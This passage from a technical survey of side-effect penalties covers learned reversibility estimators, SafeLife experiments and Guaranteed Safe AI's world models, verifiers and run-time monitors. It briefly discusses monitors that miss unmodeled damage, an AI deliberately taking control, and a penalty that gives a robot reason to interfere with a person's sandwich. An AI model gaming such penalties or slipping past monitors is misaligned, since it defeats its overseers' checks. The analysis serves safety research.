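Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to the whole world model. They pick a set of policies and a set of functions on states, and call two models value equivalent if one step of value iteration gives the same result in both for every policy and function in those sets. If a model $\hat p$ gets the rewards right and the set of policies includes all of them, the condition comes down to

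$$\sum_z \hat p(z\mid x,a)\,v(z) = \sum_z p(z\mid x,a)\,v(z)$$

for every state $x$, action $a$ and function $v$ in the set. The model needs the right averages of those functions, and the probabilities behind the averages can be wrong.

Suppose the chosen functions depend only on the robot's position. A model of the vase room can then keep the vase in its state and meet the condition exactly while predicting that every broken vase mends itself at the next step. With $\gamma=0.9$, the intact vase has a reachability of 0.9 in this model after the vase breaks, so the loss is 0.1 instead of the correct 1, even though the model merges no states.

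Adding functions to the set rules out more models, and with every possible function only the true model remains. A designer who cares about particular targets only needs to add the true reachability $R(\cdot\,;T)$ of each target $T$. Putting this function into the model's recursion returns the same function, so for $\gamma<1$ it is also the reachability that the model computes, and the score is exact. However, the designer needs the reachabilities before training the model. The designer could instead learn both together, but an error in one would then pass into the other.

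### Predicting transitions or observations

An encoder can also learn without any reward, for example by training together with a transition model that predicts the next code from the current code and the action. Allen and colleagues point out that this can easily lead to an encoder that maps every observation to 0, because the encoder produces both the model's inputs and its prediction targets. Every loss is then 0, as in the latent model with a single state.

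Total collapse is easy to notice, but partial collapse is harder because a code that records only the robot's position still predicts its own next value perfectly. The objective can even favor this code over one that also records the vase. If walking straight across breaks the vase half the time, a model that tracks the vase will make prediction errors that no amount of training can remove, while a model that leaves the vase out of its code avoids them.

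Predicting the next image prevents the collapse, because the code must then contain enough information to produce that image. Allen and colleagues object that this makes the encoder keep everything, when abstraction is meant to discard information that decisions don't need. This is less of a drawback for a side-effect penalty, because they mean decisions about the task, and the penalty may depend on details that the task doesn't. But image prediction favors whatever fills more of the image. A vase that fills 20 by 20 pixels of a 200 by 200 image accounts for 1% of it, so an encoder with limited capacity reduces its error more by encoding the wallpaper accurately.

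Allen and colleagues instead train the encoder with two other networks. An inverse model predicts which action led from one state to the next, and a discriminator judges whether two states really followed each other. This should help in the toy vase room. Walking straight and walking around both take the robot from left to right, so the inverse model can tell them apart only by whether the vase is broken. The discriminator can also reject any pair in which a broken vase comes before an intact one, provided nobody can mend it. Both signals depend on vases breaking in the training data. The experiments measured how well agents learned their tasks, so they don't show whether the codes would work for a penalty.

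Another objective tends to have the opposite effect. *Learning State Representations via Retracing in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains codes so that following a transition forward and then back returns to a similar code. The paper warns that irreversible transitions could harm the learning and calls identifying them essential. If the method failed to identify a vase breaking as irreversible, a code that left out the vase would easily satisfy the objective.

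Recent work on agents that operate computers moves further from image prediction. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) argues that a model need only capture the consequences relevant to decisions, not reproduce future screens. Its models beat world models that predict pixels and ran much faster, which is a good reason to expect more of them. But a model that keeps only what is relevant to finishing a user's task may leave out an unsaved document in another window.

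### One number for a whole screen

Several experiments from 2019 to 2021 tested learned measures of damage in simulated worlds. The largest worlds came from SafeLife, a benchmark based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced the benchmark and said that relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, tested attainable utility in SafeLife.

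The agent earns reward for building gray patterns or removing red ones. The green patterns around it do not affect the reward. A separate side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the world had run by itself. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one pattern typically adds 4.

The agent first acts randomly for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it, learns from the screens the agent collects and reduces each one to a single number, which is used as the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, another network learns the attainable utility of that reward after each action. The agent then trains for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the attainable-utility penalty.

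The comparison agent used the same training algorithm, PPO, with no penalty. The table gives the penalized agent's results relative to it.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | About the same |
| Build gray patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build gray patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

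Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli also tried a simpler penalty for every cell that differs from its initial value. It did better on side effects in two of the three tasks where nothing changes by itself, but the agent earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned no reward.

The abstraction in this design affects only the auxiliary reward. Before the autoencoder processes a screen, the program shrinks it and converts the colors to brightness, so the encoder can tell green cells from gray ones only by brightness or shape. The rest of the training uses the game's full internal state, so the network that estimates attainable utility can still respond to the destruction of a green pattern if that changes how much auxiliary reward the agent can later get. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli suspect it often does, because destroying patterns reduces what an agent can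 achieve under many rewards at once. They didn't test whether the auxiliary reward or the estimate changes when a green pattern disappears.

Replacing the encoder with a random weighted sum of the shrunken screen did not reduce side effects when the task was to remove red cells, but cut them by 48% when yellow cells appeared at random. So an untrained encoding can be enough to reduce side effects, though not reliably.

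In further runs on the task with few green cells, they varied the length of the code from 1 number to 4, 16 and 64. When the code had more than one number, each auxiliary reward was a random combination of them. Longer codes mostly gave more side effects, apparently because the resulting rewards were harder to learn, and a code that distinguishes more doesn't help if the agent can't estimate its attainable utility for those rewards. Using 4 or 8 auxiliary rewards also did worse than using one, which surprised them.

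The results also vary a lot between runs. On the same task and with the same default settings, the penalized agent caused 28% as many side effects as PPO in the main comparison but just over half as many in these further runs. The data for individual sets of levels suggest that performance depends on which levels the program happened to generate.

### Learning which way time runs

Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, also reduce each state to one number, a potential $h$, but they train the network that computes it to detect irreversible change directly. Training maximizes the average increase $h(s_{t+1})-h(s_t)$ over the steps of a randomly acting agent, with a limit on how large the changes can get. Random actions often undo a reversible change, so the increases and decreases in $h$ cancel, but they never repair a broken vase, so states with more broken vases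 get a higher $h$. The penalty on a step is a constant times the increase in $h$, or 0 if $h$ falls.

Rahaman and colleagues tested this in a seven-by-seven world where each square holds a vase with probability 1/2. $h$ stayed level while the agent moved around and jumped by about the same amount each time it broke a vase. The penalty therefore grows steadily with each vase, whereas in relative reachability each further vase adds half as much as the one before. An agent trained with the penalty broke fewer vases than one trained without it, but reached its goal less often. The researchers hadn't ensured that a route without vases existed.

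One of the network's three inputs was a map of the vases, so it never had to find them in an image. Rahaman and colleagues tested the effect of extra inputs. Adding an image of random noise left the jumps clearly visible. Adding a clock made $h$ rise by a constant amount at every step, though most of the jumps still stood out. They didn't remove or blur the map of vases, which would have tested the effect of missing information.

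The clock matters more here than it did for relative reachability, because this penalty has no baseline to subtract. In another of their worlds, tomato plants dry out unless the agent waters them, and $h$ rises as they dry. Using $h$ as a penalty would punish the agent for drying it did not cause.

A single number per state also can't represent every loss. Rahaman and colleagues warn that two states can have the same $h$ although neither is reachable from the other. For example, if a robot can enter either of two otherwise identical rooms that lock behind it, the penalty is the same for both, even if only one contains something people will need later.

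### Learning from the order of events

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, trained their estimator on the experience of an agent that was still learning, partly because a randomly acting agent may never reach the interesting parts of a world. They gave a network two observations from the same episode in random order and trained it to predict which came first. A change is probably irreversible if one observation always comes before the other, as with a glass on a table and the same glass in pieces, and probably reversible if both orders are equally common.

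This objective rewards an encoder for recording the marks that irreversible changes leave, whether or not the task depends on them. In that respect, it suits a side-effect penalty much better than predicting task value does. However, the encoder learns nothing about changes that never happen in the data, and a visible clock would make the order trivial to predict.

Their main theorem supports the method in one direction only. Let $\varphi_\pi(s,a)$ be the chance that an agent following policy $\pi$ ever returns to state $s$ after taking action $a$ there. Let $\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a)$ be the estimate from the order of events, meaning the probability that $s$ comes after the state that $a$ leads to, given that both occur in the same episode. Then

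$$\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a) \ge \tfrac12\,\varphi_\pi(s,a).$$

A low estimate therefore proves that the action is hard to undo under that policy, but a high estimate proves nothing. Suppose again that the glue works one time in a hundred and ruins the pieces when it fails. Suppose also that every episode starts with a broken vase and that the robot never breaks a mended one. Only episodes in which the repair worked contain both a broken and an intact vase, and in all of them the intact vase comes second. By this estimate, breaking a vase is perfectly reversible, although the true chance of recovery is 0.01. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent can get back, which is what a penalty needs.

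To conclude that no policy could undo an action, Grinsztajn and colleagues need a policy that gives every action at least some probability $\rho$ in every state. An action is then irreversible within $K$ steps if the estimate is below $\rho^K/2$. In one position they show from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, undoing a push takes at least 17 moves. For an agent that picks among four moves at random, the threshold for 17 steps is about one in 34 billion, which is too low for any realistic amount of data to show that an estimate falls below it.

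The experiments went better than these worst cases. In a world where walking on grass spoils it, an agent filtered out actions with low estimates, using an estimator trained beforehand on a random agent's experience. It learned to reach its goal without spoiling any grass, even during training, though it learned more slowly. In a pole-balancing task extended to 50,000 steps, agents trained with two standard algorithms reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021), a summary of the same work, reports that a random agent with the filter reached the full 50,000.

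In Sokoban, a penalty for hard-to-reverse moves helped an agent solve all 1,000 test levels. Grinsztajn and colleagues say that the reversibility estimates were highly accurate, but the main text gives no figure. Accuracy would be a poor measure anyway, because Ferret puts the share of irreversible actions at about 1%, so a detector that calls everything reversible would be right 99% of the time. A detector that catches 90% of the irreversible actions and wrongly flags 5% of the others would be right only 95% of the time, but it would be far more useful. Out of 10,000 actions, it would find 90 of the 100 irreversible ones and raise 495 false alarms.

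*When to Ask for Help* (2022) reuses the idea, training a classifier to recognize states that the agent can't get out of so that it can ask for help. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, argue that the order-of-events estimator can mislabel actions in both directions when the agent behaves too predictably. They also object to the fixed time window from which it draws its pairs. Their replacement counts how often the agent returns to the exact same state within $K$ steps. In two small standard test worlds, falls off a cliff dropped by more than 99.8% and illegal moves in a taxi game by at least 99.9%.

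However, their experiments don't show that the estimate finds irreversible actions. When an action turns out badly, the method puts the agent back in its previous state, and Sorstkins and colleagues found that this rollback was the critical component. An agent that can do this has no irreversible actions. Without the rollback, their estimate would have the same fault as the return test in the Box gridworld, because both count only exact returns. The estimate also measures what the agent does, so an agent that keeps moving toward its goal makes every step look irreversible.

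### Predicting whether a click can be undone

A computer-using agent can misclassify a permanent action as reversible, so the penalty misses a loss, or a reversible action as permanent, so the penalty counts a loss that didn't occur. Measurements of how often current systems make each error are hard to find, for both computer-using agents and robots, so the size of the problem in practice is unknown.

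Some recent systems label each kind of action instead of relying on prediction. *Revisable by Design* (2026) assigns every action a class, from reading a file, which changes nothing, to actions whose effects nobody can reasonably undo. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) tested labels of this kind. Its experiments confirmed several of the reasons given for calling actions recoverable, but they also revealed an exception in Git and cases where recovery depended on the browser. According to the paper, this evidence doesn't establish that all the labels are correct, and the paper doesn't claim that using them reduces real harm.

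A label for each action is a coarse abstraction, because it merges all the states in which the agent might take that action. Deleting a file is reversible only if a backup exists, and leaving the room is reversible only if the agent has the key. *Can You Undo It?* therefore concludes that an undo command isn't enough. The agent also needs the earlier state, permission to restore it and a tested way to do so, and restoring it mustn't destroy later work.

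In one test in *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an agent must wait for a board's approval before changing a record. The tool for changing records is labeled "reversible" because the agent can reset the field. The paper still counts an unapproved change as irreversible, because resetting the field doesn't supply the missing approval. A state that records only the field's current value can't distinguish an approved change from an unapproved one.

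*Computer-Using World Model* (2026) cites the risk of irreversible edits and deletions as a reason to simulate actions before taking them. But according to *GUI-CC* (2026), evaluations of learned world models for computer use have scored how well they predict the next screen. A model can predict the screen after "empty the trash" perfectly and still wrongly predict, two steps later, that the agent can restore the files.

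*GUI-CC* adds longer tests. One checks whether a real sequence of actions still works inside the model, which would reveal routes missing from the model. It wouldn't reveal false routes, because the recorded sequences contain no failed attempts. Another measures how much progress an agent makes inside the model, but a false route could count as progress. Neither test directly measures hidden losses.

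*UndoBench* (2026) measures recovery by injecting faults and checking whether agents repair the damage. Its main results cover two small language models on 12 groups of tasks, and supplementary results cover two larger models. This kind of test measures how reachable the old state is for a particular agent, which is the measure a penalty should use if that agent will do the repairs. It doesn't measure whether the agent could predict in advance that it would be able to recover.

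### An experiment that holds the penalty fixed

No published study appears to vary the abstraction while keeping the impact penalty the same. The SafeLife runs with longer codes come closest, but the auxiliary rewards were combinations of the numbers in the code, so changing its length changed the penalty's targets too. It also made the attainable utilities harder to learn. The results can't separate these effects.

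A cleaner experiment could use a world small enough to solve exactly. A seven-by-seven grid with five vases has at most $49\times 2^5 = 1{,}568$ states, so all 2.5 million reachabilities can be calculated and used as ground truth. Adding a key and a room that locks would introduce the corridor's false routes. The designer would choose the targets and their weights in this fine model, then keep them fixed, along with the baseline, the discount factor, $\lambda$ and the recorded trajectories.

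The experiment would vary only the encoder. One version would learn to predict task value, and others would learn from transitions alone, from images, from Allen and colleagues' pair of networks, or from the order of events. Sorting each encoder's codes into the same number of cells would keep a larger model from doing better just because of its size. A bisimulation that respects the targets should have zero error, so it would test the procedure. Merging states at random would show how badly an arbitrary abstraction does.

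For each pair of current state and baseline, the experimenter would compare the computed loss with the true one and report hidden and invented losses separately. The error rates should be reported both for all pairs and for the pairs the agent visits, because a careful agent rarely visits a state with a broken vase. Training agents on each score would then show which errors change behavior.

Training a small classifier to predict each vase's condition from the code would also help locate the cause of each error. If the classifier fails, the encoder has probably discarded the vase's condition. If it succeeds but the score is still wrong, the error comes from the predicted transitions, as in the value-equivalent model, which predicted that broken vases would become intact again.

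The experimenter should also repeat everything with training data in which no vase breaks, since a careful robot's own experience would look like that. Neither the order of events nor Allen and colleagues' discriminator could then reveal that breaking a vase is permanent.

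## What must a verified side-effect bound assume about the world?

A verifier can prove that a robot's option loss stays below some number in a model of a kitchen, but the proof applies to the real kitchen only if the model matches it in certain ways. An experimenter can compare every computed loss with the true one in a grid small enough to solve exactly, but not in a real kitchen.

### World model, specification and verifier

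*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that safety-critical AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification in the world model and issues a certificate, which may be a complete proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

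They require the world model to include every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the range of possible effects. The model should represent its own uncertainty, and people should be able to audit it. It doesn't have to be complete, because the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will work. In a footnote they add that more abstract states can make a specification easier to express and verify, but may make the predictions less accurate.

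The specification determines what is relevant, so a model of the vase room that tracks only the robot's position meets this requirement if the specification concerns only that position. Nobody has a reason to model the vase until a designer includes it in the specification.

The framework doesn't treat side effects separately, but two parts of it come close. One is a class of "conservative" specifications, such as that the AI has no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. The other is a definition of harm in an appendix, under which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. The default resembles the baseline of a reachability penalty, but the definition compares outcomes, not options. Under this definition, a robot that locks the vault key away harms nobody until someone needs the vault, unless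 the designer already counts access to the vault as part of the outcome.

Option loss does fit the formal definitions. A specification there is any function that takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1, and relative reachability after running a policy is such a number. (Attainable utility would need rescaling.) Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest writing specifications as sets of linear inequalities between reachability probabilities. A limit $b$ on relative reachability can take this form. For every group $U$ of targets, with weights $w_T$, current state $s$ and baseline $s'$, it requires

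$$\sum_{T\in U} w_T\,\big(R(s';T)-R(s;T)\big) \le b.$$

The group with the largest sum contains exactly the targets that became harder to reach, and its sum is the relative reachability score. But each $R$ is a maximum over all policies, so the verifier has to account for many policies that the robot will never run.

Their world model returns a set of possible distributions over next states for each state and action. The interval models described earlier have the same form, so a verifier can compute the two-sided bound from such a model. Enlarging the sets to be cautious can only loosen the bound, as long as the agent doesn't control which of the extra possibilities occurs. A model that lets the agent choose among them in the current state is optimistic and hides losses.

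### What has happened to the framework since 2024

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a programme based on these ideas since mid-2024, due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

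Both parts of the plan have changed. ARIA (2025) explained in November 2025 that it had stopped selecting a team to develop the machine-learning side of the workflow because the programme's leaders now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without one. Under the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the £18 million set aside for that work goes to tools for modeling and proof. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight new projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware correct.

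The thesis comes closer to addressing option loss than the 2024 paper does, though option loss isn't among the stated aims. One of its example specifications limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. Ammann also expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully.

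### What a certificate for option loss would contain

No certificate for option loss appears to exist yet. The table shows what one might contain for a robot that has just crossed a room. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Targets and weights | Vase intact, 0.3; vault open, 0.2; lamp on, 0.5 |
| Baseline and discount factor | The robot waits in the doorway; $\gamma=0.99$ |
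| Abstraction | Keeps the robot's position, the vase, the key, the vault and the lamp; merges everything else |
| Relation between model and world | In every state and for every action, the real probabilities are within total variation 0.00025 of those in the detailed model |
| Computed loss | At most 0.12 |
| Model error | At most 0.05 |
| Confidence in the data | 99% |

The two-sided bound gives the computed loss by comparing the highest possible reachabilities from the baseline with the lowest possible ones from the current state. Suppose the former are 1 for the vase, 0.9 for the vault and 1 for the lamp, and the latter are 0.8, 0.6 and 1. With weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the average drop is $0.3\times0.2+0.2\times0.3+0.5\times0=0.12$. This figure allows for the merging of states but treats the probabilities in the detailed model as exact.

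The model-error term allows for the probabilities being wrong. By the earlier simulation bound, an error of 0.00025 in the transitions can change each target's loss by at most about 0.05. Averaging over the targets can't increase this, because the weights sum to 1. So the true loss is at most $0.12+0.05=0.17$ if the stated relation holds, which the data support with 99% confidence.

If the verifier has already used intervals for the probabilities, the 0.12 includes the model error, and adding 0.05 counts it twice. For example, if nobody has ever seen a broken vase mend, the interval calculation puts the lowest reachability of an intact vase at 0 and its loss at 1. Adding 0.05 would give 1.05, although no loss can exceed 1. A bound that counts the error twice is still valid, but it may forbid harmless actions. With a limit of 0.15, the robot could cross the room at 0.12 but not at 0.17. Similarly,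 when merging states, a designer who includes the differences between members of a cell in the model-error term shouldn't also let an opponent choose the worst member.

The 99% means that if someone repeated the whole data-collection procedure many times, at least 99% of the resulting error bounds would be correct. When a bound is wrong, the certificate doesn't limit the loss, which could be as high as 1. The 99% also depends on the detailed model having the right variables and on the world not having changed since the robot collected the data. Those assumptions have no stated probability, so "99% confidence that the loss is at most 0.17" would overstate the certainty.

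In another footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simpler bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably meets a specification over $n$ steps in the model meets it in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon=0.00025$ and 100 steps, that is about 0.975. This bound covers what happens while the robot runs its policy. For option loss, the model must also be accurate about the baseline, a course of events that never happens, and about routes back that the robot may never take.

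### Errors in hand-built models

Engineers can write a world model by hand when they know or control the environment, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect such models to be the easiest to understand. Handwritten models avoid the sampling errors of learned ones, but they can leave things out.

The first kind of omission is a missing variable. Suppose the robot bumps a valve and an odorless poisonous gas fills the kitchen, as in Krakovna's example of a gas that people can't see. If the model has no variable for the air, the target "someone can cook here" still looks reachable, so the penalty doesn't count the loss. A missing variable can also make the penalty count a loss that didn't happen. If the model leaves out a spare key in a drawer, a robot that drops its own key down a drain seems to have permanently lost access to the vault.

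No check inside the model can reveal a missing variable. Refinement splits cells according to differences in the detailed model, which contains no gas. Adding the gas may not be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't settle whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on facts about human cells that the laws of physics don't determine.

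The model may instead include the right variables but leave out an effect of an action. If "walk straight across" changes only the robot's position, the vase stays intact in the model and the penalty doesn't count its loss. If the missing effect is a repair, the penalty can count a loss that hasn't happened. For example, a button that resets the fire alarm might also unlock the storeroom. If the model omits the unlocking, a robot that has shut itself out of the storeroom appears to have lost access to it, even though pressing the button would let it back in.

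A check inside the model can catch an error like this only if another part of the model contradicts it. Suppose the model includes a floor plan with the vase on the straight path, and a separate rule that the robot breaks any fragile object it walks into. A theorem prover could then find that the entry for walking conflicts with the rule. Without such a contradiction, someone has to try the action to find the error, which breaks the vase.

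Most hand-built models also assume that anything not listed as changing stays the same. This frame assumption saves the modeler from writing out everything that each action leaves unchanged. The assumption causes the most trouble in the baseline. If the model has no rule for the person eating the sandwich, it predicts that the sandwich will still be there when the robot does nothing. Once the person has eaten it, the robot is penalized for a loss it didn't cause. This gives the robot a reason to take the sandwich away first, which is the kind of interference the baseline should have prevented.

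The same assumption can hide a loss in the current state. Suppose the robot carries the watering can to another floor. If the model has no rule for plants drying out, the tomato plants stay healthy in the model until the robot brings the can back, so the option of having healthy plants seems safe. In reality, the plants are dead by then. The model is consistent in both cases, so checking it internally won't reveal the error. But this error is the easiest of the three to find from outside, because someone can leave the robot idle and watch what changes.

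A cautious modeler could replace the frame assumption with a set of possibilities, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for human behavior. The model would then allow the person either to eat the sandwich or to leave it. Suppose the robot only walks to the next room, and $\gamma=1$. The bound compares the best case for the baseline, where the person leaves the sandwich and its reachability is 1, with the worst case for the current state, where the person eats it and its reachability is 0. The bound on the loss is therefore 1, although the robot never touched the sandwich.

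The verifier can remove this invented loss by requiring the person to make the same choice in both calculations. The difference is then 0 whatever the person chooses. But the certificate now also assumes that nothing the robot did influenced the person's choice. An agent that steers people through butterfly effects, like the one that serves apricots to change a vote, would violate this assumption.

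### Monitoring the model while the robot runs

Since some errors show up only in the real world, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system after deployment for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and having a trustworthy backup take over if they appear. Switching the system off isn't always safe, for example when it is controlling a moving car. Ammann's thesis also includes run-time monitoring as an additional layer of defense.

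In the simplest version, the monitor compares each transition with the model. If every distribution the model allows gives the observed next cell a probability of 0, the model is wrong and the certificate is void. Other observations are only evidence for or against the model. For example, if the model allows a glue to work with a probability between 0.79 and 0.81, the probability that the first three attempts all fail is at most $0.21^3$, or about 0.009. A monitor could raise an alarm after three such failures, though it would occasionally raise a false one.

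Models differ in how easily an observation can contradict them. After smoothing, or with a softmax output, every transition has a positive probability, so no single observation can rule the model out. A model that allows almost anything is also hard to contradict. Allowing more possibilities makes alarms rarer but loosens the bound on the loss.

The monitor also can't detect changes in anything the abstraction removes. In the position-only room, the robot walks straight across, breaks the vase and ends up on the right. The model predicts only the robot's position, and that prediction is correct, so no alarm sounds. An invisible gas would go unnoticed for the same reason, at least until it affected something the model tracks. The monitor doesn't test the reachabilities either. If the certificate relies on the robot being able to return to the storeroom, that assumption is tested only when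 the robot goes back there.

Even when the monitor works, its alarm can come too late. Suppose the model tracks the vase but omits that walking straight across breaks it. The robot walks across, the vase breaks, and only then does the monitor report a transition that should have been impossible, which voids the certificate. Stopping at that point limits the loss to 0.01 if there are a hundred vases, each a separate target with equal weight, but it saves nothing if there is only one.

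*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann's post defending the framework, describes a design that tries to intervene before damage occurs. An advanced controller runs the system while a simpler fallback controller stands by. The verifier checks only that the advanced controller keeps the system in states from which the fallback can recover, so it has to look only a few steps ahead.

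That check is a reachability guarantee for one target, a safe operating state. A designer could extend it to other targets, and the robot would then refuse any step that might put a listed option out of reach. But the check before each step uses the same model. If the model omits that walking straight breaks the vase, the check treats that step as recoverable. The design protects against losses that the model can predict. When a loss occurs that the model can't predict, the monitor protects against repeating it.

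### Can anyone establish the link between model and world?

Researchers disagree about whether the relation in the certificate can ever be established outside closed settings. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to machines in the physical world. His main example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain bugs in the code, but they proved nothing about the landing, or even about whether a faulty transistor would stop the program. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software.

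Dickson adds that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell was near the limit of what researchers could do. Even with a good model, someone would have to measure the starting conditions and confirm that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that some proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for safety work.

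Ammann mainly replies that a model has to be sound, not exact. A model that only bounds the temperature below 50 degrees is useful if that bound always holds. A sound model can also start from ranges, so nobody has to measure everything exactly. In a comment, Martinez Suñe similarly objects to Dickson's claim that the approach depends on proving a failure rate of zero, since a specification can allow a small probability of harm. Ammann also cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its designers couldn't easily simulate the soft rubber on the bat, so they approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot beat most of the human players it was meant to beat.

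The springs show that a crude abstraction can work well for a task. But as Ammann acknowledges, that abstraction has no certified error bound, so it is not an example of the relation a certificate needs. It was also tuned to one game, and nobody tested whether it predicts what the robot might damage.

The argument for soundness is stronger, and it answers Dickson's demand for exact starting conditions. But it works only for variables the modeler has listed, because only those can have a range. This is a particular problem for a reachability penalty, because side effects often involve things that nobody considered when defining the task.

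A modeler could allow for the unlisted variables by assuming that at each step, with some probability $\delta$, something happens that the model doesn't describe. By the trap formula from earlier, with $\gamma=0.99$, this can add up to about 0.05 to the loss bound if $\delta$ is 0.00025, 0.18 if it is 0.001, and nearly 1 if it is 0.01. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* dismissed the idea that anyone could build sound models that aren't vacuous. By this calculation, that objection holds where unmodeled events happen once in a hundred steps, but not where they happen once in ten thousand.

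The allowance $\delta$ also needs evidence. To show with 99% confidence that it is at most 0.00025, a robot would need about 18,000 independent steps without a surprise. Those steps would have to include the risky actions, and the sensors would have to be able to detect the surprises. Otherwise, a robot could pass the test because it avoided risky actions or couldn't detect a gas leak.

The certificate gives a bound provided that the model describes the world, and run-time monitoring tests part of that condition. The same commenter thought monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That objection holds against anyone who presents the certificate as unconditional, but it misreads what the certificate guarantees.

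People are probably the hardest part of an open environment to model. Another commenter on the same post asked how anyone would construct a sound model of human psychology. A model that allows every possible human choice is sound, but, as in the sandwich example, it makes the bound useless unless the verifier also assumes that the robot doesn't influence people.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer doubts about world models in two ways. First, they argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. This is true of the rules in the model, which a critic can read and challenge one at a time, but less true of the frame assumption, a single line that covers every fact the modeler left out. Second, they argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible.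 This fits the scenarios they have in mind, in which an AI deliberately takes control. It gives little reason to expect accurate models of accidental damage, because a robot can plan a perfect route across the room without predicting what happens to the vase.

A reader of Dickson's post made the more practical point that he had attacked much broader claims than some proponents make. Proving that arbitrary DNA is harmless might require simulating the human body, but proving that a synthesizer can't produce certain listed pathogens doesn't. The equivalent for side effects is to certify that a few named options stay open, which is all a certificate with a fixed target list covers.

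Software is the best place to start with such a certificate, because a file system's state is a finite list of bytes and every change to it goes through the operating system. If the operating system's code has been verified, "nothing else changes" can be a theorem instead of an assumption. A certificate that an agent can still restore a deleted document could then rest on proofs about the backup system and the agent's permissions. Ammann cites a precedent from a US defense research program. In that program, formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

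Dickson's point about the faulty transistor still applies to such a system, and so does the problem of boundaries. Once an agent sends an email, the consequences depend on the recipient, whom the file-system model doesn't include. ARIA's move toward cybersecurity suits environments where the link is easiest to establish, although the new thesis gives other reasons for the move. AI is getting better at attacking software, and it may also make proofs about large systems much easier to produce. For climate, epidemic and economic models, the thesis suggests that verifiers may need to check consistency instead of correctness. This is more realistic, but a consistent model can still omit something important, such as the gas.
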